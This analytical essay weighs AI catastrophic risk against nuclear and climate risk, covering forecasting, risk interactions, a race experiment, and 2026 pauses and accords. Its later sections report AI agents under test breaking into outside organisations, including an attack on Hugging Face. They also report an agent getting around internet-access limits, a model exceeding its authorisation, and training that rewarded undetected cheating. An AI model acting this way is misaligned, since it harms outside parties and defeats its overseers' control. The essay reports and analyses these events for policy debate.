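A projection of 2.8°C describes a likely outcome, and the climate could turn out to be more sensitive than expected. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) considered a gradual doubling of carbon dioxide. Its best estimate was that the world would be 1.8°C warmer when the doubling was complete, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 1.2°C and 2.4°C. If warming by 2100 scales with that figure, and 2.8°C is the central projection, the upper end is

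2.8 × 2.4 / 1.8 = 3.7°C

By a rough calculation, there would be about a 5% chance of exceeding it. That may be slightly too high, because UNEP has usually published figures that warming has a two-in-three chance of staying below. But the calculation leaves out the possibility that governments weaken their policies or that thawing ground releases more carbon than expected.

Warming of 3.7°C would be terrible, but it is far below the level at which heat alone could make most of the inhabited world unliveable. Sherwood and Huber (2010) calculated how much warming would make the air so hot and humid that even a healthy person resting in the shade would overheat and die. Small regions would start to reach that limit after about 7°C of global warming, and most places where people now live would reach it after 11 or 12°C. Later experiments suggest that people die at lower temperatures than Sherwood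 and Huber assumed, so these figures may be too high.

Other extreme outcomes depend on more than temperature. The IPCC couldn't rule out a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high and ice sheets broke up quickly. It thought the Atlantic currents that warm Europe would probably not collapse this century, though some researchers have since argued that they might. Either could do enormous damage without reaching the usual threshold for a global catastrophe.

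Kemp and colleagues (2022) argue in *Climate Endgame* that scientists have studied the worst cases far too little. They worry most about combinations, such as harvest failures that lead to wars and leave governments unable to deal with the next disaster. Nobody can calculate the probability of such a sequence from physics, because it depends on how people would respond. The argument for putting climate change first is therefore strongest when it relies on harm that is happening now, since an argument based on the collapse of civilisation faces much the same uncertainty as the one about AI.

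### Whether AI risk estimates are good enough for policy

The best-known criticism of AI risk estimates is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They say that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that none of them works for predictions of human extinction.

Nothing in the past closely resembles extinction caused by AI, so forecasters lack the kind of past cases that insurers use to price car insurance. People have compared it to the extinction of animals and to the Industrial Revolution, but neither comparison reveals much about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

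Reliable theory could make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, and they can use physics to work out how often large ones should occur. AI has no equivalent theory. Some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control AGI.

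That leaves personal judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ enormously. In one large tournament, the higher estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the lower ones from superforecasters, who are generalists with accurate records on short-range questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't tell from such records whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Showing that she was the worse forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

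These numbers are so large partly because few of the imagined events are rare and the two forecasters answer different questions. A test that contained only rare events would give an answer much faster. If someone gave each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and was right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened. But nobody has 300 past events that resemble an AI takeover, so the objection about past cases still stands.

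Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Under a common scoring rule, a forecaster who gives a zero chance to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They say this encourages uncertain forecasters to choose a number near the top of their range.

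The point about the scoring rule is weaker than the others. They acknowledge in a footnote that the rule rewards people for reporting the average of the probabilities they consider possible. Someone who thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely should report about 0.5%. That is 50 times the lower figure, but it is hardly an exaggeration, because it is the right number for calculating the expected loss from a single event.

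Their political argument doesn't depend on such details. They think a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that it should reject limits on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They don't object to forecasts of more ordinary matters, such as how AI will affect jobs, because forecasters can build a relevant track record.

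But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that limits on AI development would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know this. Aryeh Englander raised this objection in a comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, and added that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

### Catastrophic, not existential

Two writers argued in Breakthrough Journal in November 2026 that talk of extinction distorts the debate about AI, though they accept that AI could do terrible damage. They have spent much of their careers criticising predictions of environmental doom, so they are unlikely allies for people who would put climate change first. They say new dangers usually turn out to resemble old ones, so the remedies are more familiar than either side supposes. In their view, the main danger is misuse by governments, criminals and terrorists.

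One work the essay criticizes is a 2025 RAND study, in which Vermeer and colleagues tried to rule out various ways AI could cause extinction. They ruled out nuclear war because there aren't enough warheads to kill everyone, but not geoengineering, because an AI might secretly produce huge amounts of very powerful greenhouse gases. The essay argues that an AI able to secretly take over so much industry could presumably build more warheads too. This criticism is fair. The comparison also shows why extinction is a poor test for setting priorities, since that test would rule out a nuclear war that killed two billion people.

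The essay is less convincing when it calls misalignment an incoherent idea. Its reason is that people describe an AI as misaligned both when it follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and when it ignores an instruction not to hack a website. Many researchers would call the first case misuse and only the second misalignment. The essay also points out that people disagree about what AI should do in general, but they don't need to settle that to notice that an AI has broken into a company its developers never told it to attack.

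OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Breakthrough Journal attributes the attack to impossible tasks, a poorly secured test environment, the deliberate disabling of the usual safeguards, and training that had rewarded undetected cheating. It compares such tests to test flights, which push an aircraft to its limits so that engineers can find its faults. That explanation is probably right, and it gives no reason to think that the agents were conscious or had wishes of their own. But the agents harmed a company outside the test, and a developer in a hurry could repeat all of those mistakes with a more capable system, whether or not it was conscious.

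### Whether refusing to estimate is a way of ranking

Supporters of AI forecasts reply that governments rank risks even when they refuse to put numbers on them, because spending money on nuclear security means giving AI a lower priority for that money. Suppose a billion dollars would either lower the annual chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points or cut the annual chance of an equally bad AI catastrophe by a tenth. Nuclear security is the better choice only if the annual chance of an AI catastrophe is below 0.1%, so a minister who chooses it without estimating that chance is still acting as if it were that low.

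The reply is correct about choices of this kind, but the hidden estimate may be very vague. The threshold falls to 0.02% if the same money would cut the AI risk by half, and rises to 1% if it would cut the risk by only a hundredth. The minister may not know which of these is closer to the truth, and even a precise forecast of the danger would leave her guessing how much the money would reduce it.

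Some policies can be justified without estimating the danger. Better protection against the theft of AI models would be worth paying for just to prevent ordinary crime, and a duty to report serious accidents would also be worth its expense. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies like these, and the reply doesn't apply to them. It is much stronger when the policy is a common rule that slows every developer. Such a rule would be expensive and its benefit would depend on how large the danger is, so refusing to estimate the danger amounts to letting the race continue.

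Nuclear war would also fail Narayanan and Kapoor's three tests. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, and only one side had them. No country has used them in the 81 years since, but even if the risk had been 3.7% a year, there would have been about a 5% chance of going that long without another use, so the record rules out very little. The models of soot and famine assume that the weapons have been launched, so they can't predict whether anyone will launch them. Estimates of that likelihood rest on judgement, much as estimates for AI do, but people know much more about how a nuclear war would kill.

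Governments negotiated New START without agreeing on the probability of a nuclear war. It was enough that they knew what the weapons could do and could count one another's missiles. If that was reasonable, a lack of reliable probabilities can't by itself be a reason to put AI last. Nuclear arms control is better understood than the remedies for AI risk, because inspectors know what to look for, but a proven remedy is of limited use while the governments concerned won't schedule talks.

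### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics often say that warnings about extinction distract from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The participants read news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. They then said how much various risks worried them.

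Reading the headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, people were considerably more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to a University of Zurich press release.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, overstates the result by taking it to show that the distraction claim is simply untrue. Reading a few headlines is very different from years of news coverage, and people can say they are worried without giving anything up. A parliament has limited time for debate, and a charity can't give the same million dollars to two causes. The public could worry about both kinds of harm while lawmakers dealt with only one. The experiments were also about different harms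 from AI, so they don't show whether fear of AI reduces concern about nuclear war or climate change.

Evensen and colleagues (2021) questioned the same British residents before and during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that their concern about climate change had not fallen. This is some evidence against psychologists' suggestion that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new danger displaces an old one. If a disease that had shut down the country didn't displace concern about climate change, warnings about future AI seem unlikely to.

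Warnings of extinction may also fail to move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have produced no lasting public movement, because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth. They find that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, campaigners who want to slow the AI race might do better to talk about present harms, and would have less reason to see the people who study those harms as competitors.

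Some climate campaigners, such as McKibben, who signed the Statement on AI Risk, also see no need to choose between the two causes. A limit on building data centres could serve both, by reducing emissions and slowing frontier AI. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's, and Daily Sabah attributes the increase to higher demand for electricity and a revival of coal power. Data centres account for a growing part of that demand. A limit on the largest training runs would do less for the climate, because companies could use the same data centres to serve more customers.

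## The case for treating AI as a factor in every other risk

Anyone who ranks AI above or below nuclear war has to assume that they are separate dangers, and some specialists reject that assumption. If AI makes nuclear war more likely, part of the danger from nuclear weapons is also a danger from AI, and it is unclear which of the two it should be counted under.

### AI as a multiplier

Angela Kellett, who began her career in nuclear non-proliferation, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) that AI "changes the speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist". Her conclusion comes from eighteen months of meetings that the federation held with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded the federation in 1945,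 so it is not an AI group promoting its own subject, but the institute paid for the project.

The project's main report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), uses a formula that is common in national security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

The threat is whoever might do harm, the vulnerability is the weakness that lets them do it, and the consequence is the damage. AI could affect all three. It could help an attacker find flaws in software, add systems that nobody fully understands, and leave people less time to contain a failure. Risk is the product of the three terms, so if AI raised each by 20%, the risk would rise by 73%. AI could also reduce the risk by 4% if it raised the threat by 20%, lowered the vulnerability by 20%, and left the consequence unchanged.

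This argument doesn't depend on anyone building a superintelligence. People who think AI is overhyped can still worry that generals will trust it too much.

### How AI could make nuclear war more likely

Drones that choose their own targets attract most of the public concern about military AI. In a chapter written around the time of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke judged that swarms of such drones were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future, even though they set the threshold at only a million deaths. They cited an estimate that an attack with 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million, but doubted that manufacturers could supply enough drones for a catastrophe. That doubt looks weaker now that Ukraine makes millions of small drones a year. Their other reason, that states already have more destructive weapons, is stronger.

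They worried more about the use of AI in and around nuclear forces, and described six ways it could lead to escalation. Only the most direct involves letting a machine authorise a launch or choose targets, which few states seem to want. Some American commentators have called for an AI version of the Soviet "dead hand", but senior defence officials have insisted on keeping a person in the loop.

AI could also do harm without being part of the command system. It might fail in a power grid that the system relies on, or produce a flood of convincing false reports during a crisis. Hackers could also use it to attack the command system itself. Maas and colleagues found no evidence at the time that states were systematically using AI in cyberattacks. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes such attacks more plausible, though a nuclear command network is presumably much harder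 to enter than a company's servers.

A war could start in several ways. A state might attack because it expected to win. A leader might launch because of false information, or a third party might trick two states into fighting each other. Human and technical errors might also combine to launch weapons without any proper decision. Human control over the launch order would help most with that last danger but would do little to stop a leader who believed a false report.

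In early warning of nuclear attack, AI could combine satellite and radar data faster than analysts can, and might well raise fewer false alarms. But nobody has launched a large nuclear missile attack, so developers have no real examples to test such a system on. The Federation of American Scientists finds that they often have to rely on simulations, people who try to trick the system, and lessons from other fields.

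People may also trust a good system too much. Suppose AI cut the number of false alarms to a tenth but made officers twenty times as likely to believe each one. Mistaken launches would become twice as likely. Petrov doubted his satellites' warning in 1983 partly because five missiles seemed too few for a real attack. An officer whose AI had been right for ten years might have believed the warning.

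The federation worries most about shorter decision times. Each side may expect the other to use the minutes saved by faster analysis to strike first. Those minutes could instead give a leader more time to think, since a missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States no matter how quickly a computer detects it.

AI might also weaken second-strike forces, the weapons that a state expects to survive an attack and use in reply. Many of them are on submarines, which cheap autonomous naval drones might become able to track. If a country had four submarines at sea and an attacker had an independent 10% chance of destroying each one, it would destroy all four only once in 10,000 attempts. At 50% each, it would succeed about 6% of the time. The chances would probably not be independent, because a method that found one submarine could find the others too, and that makes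 losing all four more likely.

Most nuclear states also have missiles on land, and Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents applies here too. Britain is more exposed because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines. But a state might fire first in a crisis if it merely believed that a rival could find its submarines.

Most of this technology does not have to be frontier AI. A program that recognises the sound of a submarine may be small and specialised, so a shared rule that slowed the leading labs might not delay it. Frontier models matter more for cyberattacks, false information, and any general-purpose assistant that advises commanders.

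### What governments have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have a similar policy. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. The wider scope matters because an AI could give a president a false warning and leave the decision to him without contradicting what Biden and Xi said.

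The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution in December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States and Russia voted against it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects the American vote with Trump's aim of winning a race for global dominance in AI. If that is right, the race has already made it harder to limit a nuclear danger. A year later, according to ETV Bharat, 75 countries that support a ban on nuclear weapons repeated the call for human control at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted.

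American and Chinese experts have proposed more specific rules. In September 2026, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University suggested that both countries ban autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems and set up a military hotline for AI incidents. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", since two governments could use the term for very different amounts of automation. Neither government had endorsed these ideas, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

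Trump and Xi ended their summit later that month without a formal agreement on AI, although American officials announced plans for an incident line (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the arrangement has no enforcement or verification. A hotline could still be useful without either, because it is meant to let one side explain an accident before the other retaliates.

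Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that governments may find it easier to agree about AI in nuclear systems than about other AI or nuclear questions. The statement by Biden and Xi supports this, but it was an easy promise to make because neither country appears to have wanted machines to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

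### Electricity, emissions and energy savings

AI affects climate change most visibly through the electricity that data centres use. Their demand rose by 17% in 2025, while global electricity demand rose by 3%, according to *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* from the International Energy Agency (IEA). In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity, up from 485 in 2025. The energy needed for a given task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but people now ask for videos and long autonomous tasks that can use thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply.

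Competition adds to the emissions. Companies that don't want to wait for a grid connection are planning their own gas-fired power stations, mostly in the United States, and these could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030.

The IEA expects data centres to account for around 350 million tonnes of emissions in 2035, about 2% of the total from electricity generation. If they emitted that much every year from 2035 to 2100, their emissions would total nearly 23 billion tonnes. The IPCC estimates that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C, so this would add about a hundredth of a degree. That warming is worth avoiding, but it hardly changes the chance of a climate catastrophe.

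AI's indirect effects could be larger, in either direction. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is nearly four times what all data centres are expected to use in 2030. Most of the examples are routine improvements, such as running factories more efficiently and predicting when equipment will fail. AI might also help researchers discover better materials for batteries and solar panels. Venture capital for this kind of industrial innovation almost doubled in 2025, which suggests that investors believe in it, but investment is weak evidence of how much carbon it will save.

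The savings depend on companies adopting these tools, and many energy companies lack the skills or data to do so. AI's energy use is growing faster than its use to cut emissions, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. AI could also make economies grow faster, which the IEA thinks would raise energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035. Subtracting the 3% saving leaves a net change between a 2% fall and a 1% rise, before counting the energy used by data centres. The IEA thinks energy policy and energy technology matter much more than AI-driven growth. The case for treating AI as a major factor in climate risk is therefore much weaker than the case for treating it as a factor in nuclear risk.

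### How other dangers could affect the race

War can make governments want AI more. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. A government that believes this will be reluctant to slow its own AI programme. Data centres have also become targets, which gives governments another reason to treat AI companies as part of their defences.

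Nuclear tension could have a similar effect. In January 2025 Trump announced the "Golden Dome", a large expansion of American missile defence. A rival might fear that the United States would use AI to find most of its missiles before a war and that the dome would stop the rest. It could respond by building more missiles, keeping them on higher alert or putting more AI into its own warning system, any of which would give the United States more to fear. The federation adds that leaders who expect a rival to gain a permanent lead in AI may try to disrupt its data centres.

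Distrust over one issue also spreads to others. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) sees little sign that states can separate nuclear questions from their wider rivalry, and cites Russia's suspension of New START as an example. AI diplomacy is going no better at the United Nations. In November 2026 a committee approved a draft on the non-military uses of AI by only 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026).

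The effect of climate change on the race is more speculative. Kemp and colleagues worry that failed harvests could lead to wars, and a government at war would have little interest in pausing AI. But a poorer world might also have less money and electricity for data centres, and a war over Taiwan could slow frontier AI for years by stopping the supply of chips. Fear can also lead rivals to cooperate, as when the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis. So a more dangerous world would probably intensify the race in many cases, but not all.

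### Dividing a shared risk

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear catastrophe this century would be 3% without AI and is 5% with it. Suppose also that the chance of some other AI catastrophe is 4%, and that at most one of these catastrophes can happen. The total risk is then 9%. It is hard to decide whether to count the extra 2 percentage points as nuclear risk or AI risk, since they depend on the world having both AI and nuclear weapons.

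| Where the extra 2 points go | AI | Nuclear weapons | Total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to AI | 6% | 3% | 9% | 67% |
| All to nuclear weapons | 4% | 5% | 9% | 44% |
| Half to each | 5% | 4% | 9% | 56% |
| All to both (counted twice) | 6% | 5% | 11% | 55% |

Whether AI or nuclear weapons rank as the larger danger depends on which is assigned the extra points, even though the actual risks are the same either way. Counting the points twice inflates the total by more than a fifth, but AI's share still looks reasonable, so a reader who saw only that share would not notice the mistake. Double counting can easily happen when AI specialists and nuclear specialists each publish a figure for their own subject and someone else adds the figures together.

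None of the three consistent divisions is the correct one. Without AI, the total would fall by 6 points, and without nuclear weapons it would fall by 5. Those figures add up to 11 because both include the same 2 points, which either change alone would remove. Doctors face the same problem with smoking and asbestos, which together cause lung cancers that neither would have caused alone. One attraction of splitting the 2 points equally is that AI's share then equals the average of the reductions from removing it before and after nuclear weapons. Gan divided the risk from racing in the same way. But an equal split is still a convention, and anyone who estimates AI's share of all catastrophic risk, as the expert panel LEAP has, needs to say which convention they used.

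The accounts also need to include any risks AI reduces, or they will overstate its net contribution to risk. If AI made warning systems more reliable and lowered the nuclear risk from 3% to 2%, its net contribution would be 3 percentage points instead of 4.

### When everything counts as AI risk

The claim that AI affects everything can justify almost any priority. A campaigner could use it to attribute part of the danger from pandemics, famine or financial crises to AI, and then argue that work on AI risk should get the money meant for those problems. Electricity affects all of those dangers too, but nobody ranks it as a top global risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence* argues that experts who study each technology in isolation miss how AI amplifies the others. That is a good reason for those experts to talk to one another, but it doesn't show how large the interactions are.

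The best reply is to count only the extra risk that a particular action would remove. AI's effect on famine then gives no support to an AI policy unless the policy would prevent some famines. This also avoids the problem of dividing the shared points. In the example above, consider three actions that cost the same:

- An agreement to keep AI out of nuclear warning and launch systems removes half of the extra 2 points, which is 1 point.
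- A slowdown in frontier AI removes a quarter of the other AI risk, which is also 1 point, and doesn't affect military systems.
- Taking missiles off high alert removes a fifth of the whole nuclear risk of 5%, which is 1 point again.

The value of these actions doesn't depend on whether we count the shared risk under AI or nuclear weapons, but their benefits can overlap. The agreement would lower the nuclear risk from 5% to 4%. Taking missiles off alert would then remove a fifth of that, or 0.8 percentage points, so together they would remove 1.8 points instead of 2.

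How much AI adds to the nuclear risk matters more for some of these actions than for others. If AI added nothing, the agreement would achieve nothing, but taking missiles off high alert would still remove 0.6 points.

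## Whether competing developers cut safety, and whether joint limits work

Any estimate of what a slowdown would achieve depends on the assumptions that developers take risks because they have rivals and that someone could get all of them to slow down. An experiment published in July 2026 provides some evidence about how people behave in a race. What companies and governments did that year provides more, but it is harder to interpret.

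### A race between paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of people play rival companies developing a new technology. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player's company forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. Each player earned 1 unit per round if both played Safe and 2 if both played Unsafe. If only one played Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player with the most steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players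 who tied split the prize.

Only players who won or tied the race could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in it. Their risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a player in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in a third of rounds faced a 20% risk.

These rules give the following expected earnings for one player in a nine-round race.

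| How the pair played | 10% group | 60% group | 90% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| The player chose Unsafe once, the rival never | 109 | 103 | 99 |

In the 60% and 90% groups, two players who both stayed Safe did much better than two who both raced. But a single Unsafe choice could beat a Safe rival, and it raised a player's expected earnings by about 70%. The 10% group hardly faced a dilemma, because racing didn't lower the pair's expected earnings.

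Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's general attitude to risk to predict how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. After the first round, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. Even the difference between this group and the 60% group is hard to interpret, because South Africans made up 69% of the first and only 23% of the second. The effect of the risk level was no longer statistically clear once the analysis allowed for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

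A rival's last move predicted behaviour much better than the size of the risk did. The odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe, which would correspond to a rise from a 50% chance to a 70% chance. Part of this may reflect differences between pairs, because the association was only about half as strong when the analysis gave each pair its own general level of Unsafe play.

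The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant, and not significant in an analysis that ignored players' opening moves. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely than those behind to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

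### From volunteers to companies

The rules gave players who were behind an unusually good reason to take risks. A setback could affect only winners and players who tied, so someone who chose Unsafe and still lost faced no penalty for it. A company that is behind in AI has no such protection, because its system could cause a disaster without being the best.

A setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, while an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. Companies would bear only part of the damage, which could make them more reckless than the volunteers. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more often people would choose Safe without one, the comparison that would be most useful for estimating competition's share of the risk.

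Company leaders also differ from the players, who were playing for a few pounds on a website. Leaders answer to boards, customers and courts, and they plan over years. They can rarely see how much care a rival takes, whereas the players saw every choice their rival made.

The tendency to copy a rival is perhaps the result most likely to carry over to companies. It applied to safe choices as well as unsafe ones, as players whose rivals had just chosen Safe were more likely to switch to Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. When the maximum risk was 90%, the most successful strategy was to start Safe and then copy the rival, although the researchers had to add a lot of random behaviour to match what people had done. If companies also copy their rivals, a visible cut in safety by one company could spread, and so could visible restraint.

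### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

Competition caused a company's decision only if the company would have decided differently without rivals. The clearest example is Anthropic's February 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

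Competition played a part here, because whether Anthropic pauses now depends on how close its rivals are. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can take more safety precautions when it is further ahead. But Anthropic changed a promise about the future, which doesn't show that it had cut any existing safeguard. The change is also defensible on safety grounds. If one lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would, as in Gan's model, even a company that cares deeply about safety might refuse to pause alone.

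The evidence that competition caused the year's accidents is much weaker. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, AI agents under test reached real systems that had nothing to do with the tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US government website between May and August.

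In *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, published in Pearls and Irritations, the economist Kenneth Rogoff uses the Hugging Face attack to argue that the United States and China are neglecting safety in their hurry. But he attributes the attack itself to human error and hubris, which could also affect a company with no competitors. Competition would be responsible if engineers had skipped checks to save time or managers had ignored warnings to meet a release date. Rogoff offers no evidence that either happened. People in a hurry plausibly make more mistakes, but the accidents alone aren't enough to determine how many more.

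They also don't show that OpenAI and Anthropic are the most careless developers. A company that watches its agents closely will find more problems than one that doesn't, and it will look worse if it publishes them.

Both companies also stopped work that they would have continued if they cared only about staying ahead. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments (simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error) for several weeks.

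OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. It said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where software tools were involved, and would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

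OpenAI's decision to shelve a planned release while its rivals kept selling their models is probably the best evidence against the simple view that competition makes developers cut safety. But OpenAI could have made the same choice without worrying about a catastrophe, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its authority. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, had also opened an investigation into several leading AI companies (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

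The August pauses were short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run. A two-week pause is short compared with China's lag of six or seven months, but it matters more among American companies, which can overtake one another within weeks.

Most of these pauses also followed an accident. If companies slow down mainly after a visible failure, this will help with dangers that give some warning, but not with a system whose first serious failure is a catastrophe. GPT-6.1 Astra is an encouraging exception, because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests.

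Temporary pauses are consistent with some race models, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, in which a leader slows down for a while if the hazard is large enough. But they count against the claim that competing developers can never stop. However, the models mainly predict that competing developers will do less safety work from day to day, and outsiders can't see how much staff time and computing power the companies give to it. So the events of 2026 are good evidence that competition affects what companies promise, but they offer much less evidence about how it affects their ordinary precautions.

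### What the companies agreed to

Calls for joint restraint in 2026 included an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, which it could do without anyone else's agreement. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Neither company's promise limited how fast it would develop AI.

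The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It is one page long and commits each company to four things:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that stop them from breaking into other systems
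- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives these reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

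The Accord contains no penalties, although Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the Accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, so a company could choose its own auditor and tests. It does not address the speed of development, and no Chinese company signed it.

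The Accord could still do some good. Its controls on access to other systems are aimed at the kind of accident that happened that summer, and an outside auditor might well notice a badly configured test. Such accidents embarrass the company responsible and expose it to lawsuits, so it has a reason to prevent them whatever its rivals do. The Accord's promises are therefore easier to keep than a promise to slow down, which would hurt a company more if its rivals broke it.

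### From October to December

The US government's next steps also dealt mainly with accidents and misuse. On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Super intelligence" is now the administration's name for AI in general. The Force will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to make recommendations, so they should arrive in February 2027. Its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

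The Force began by telling AI labs to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton is considering making such reports compulsory, which would go further than the Accord. He told an interviewer that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", but he also said officials should avoid "holding people back from making these developments".

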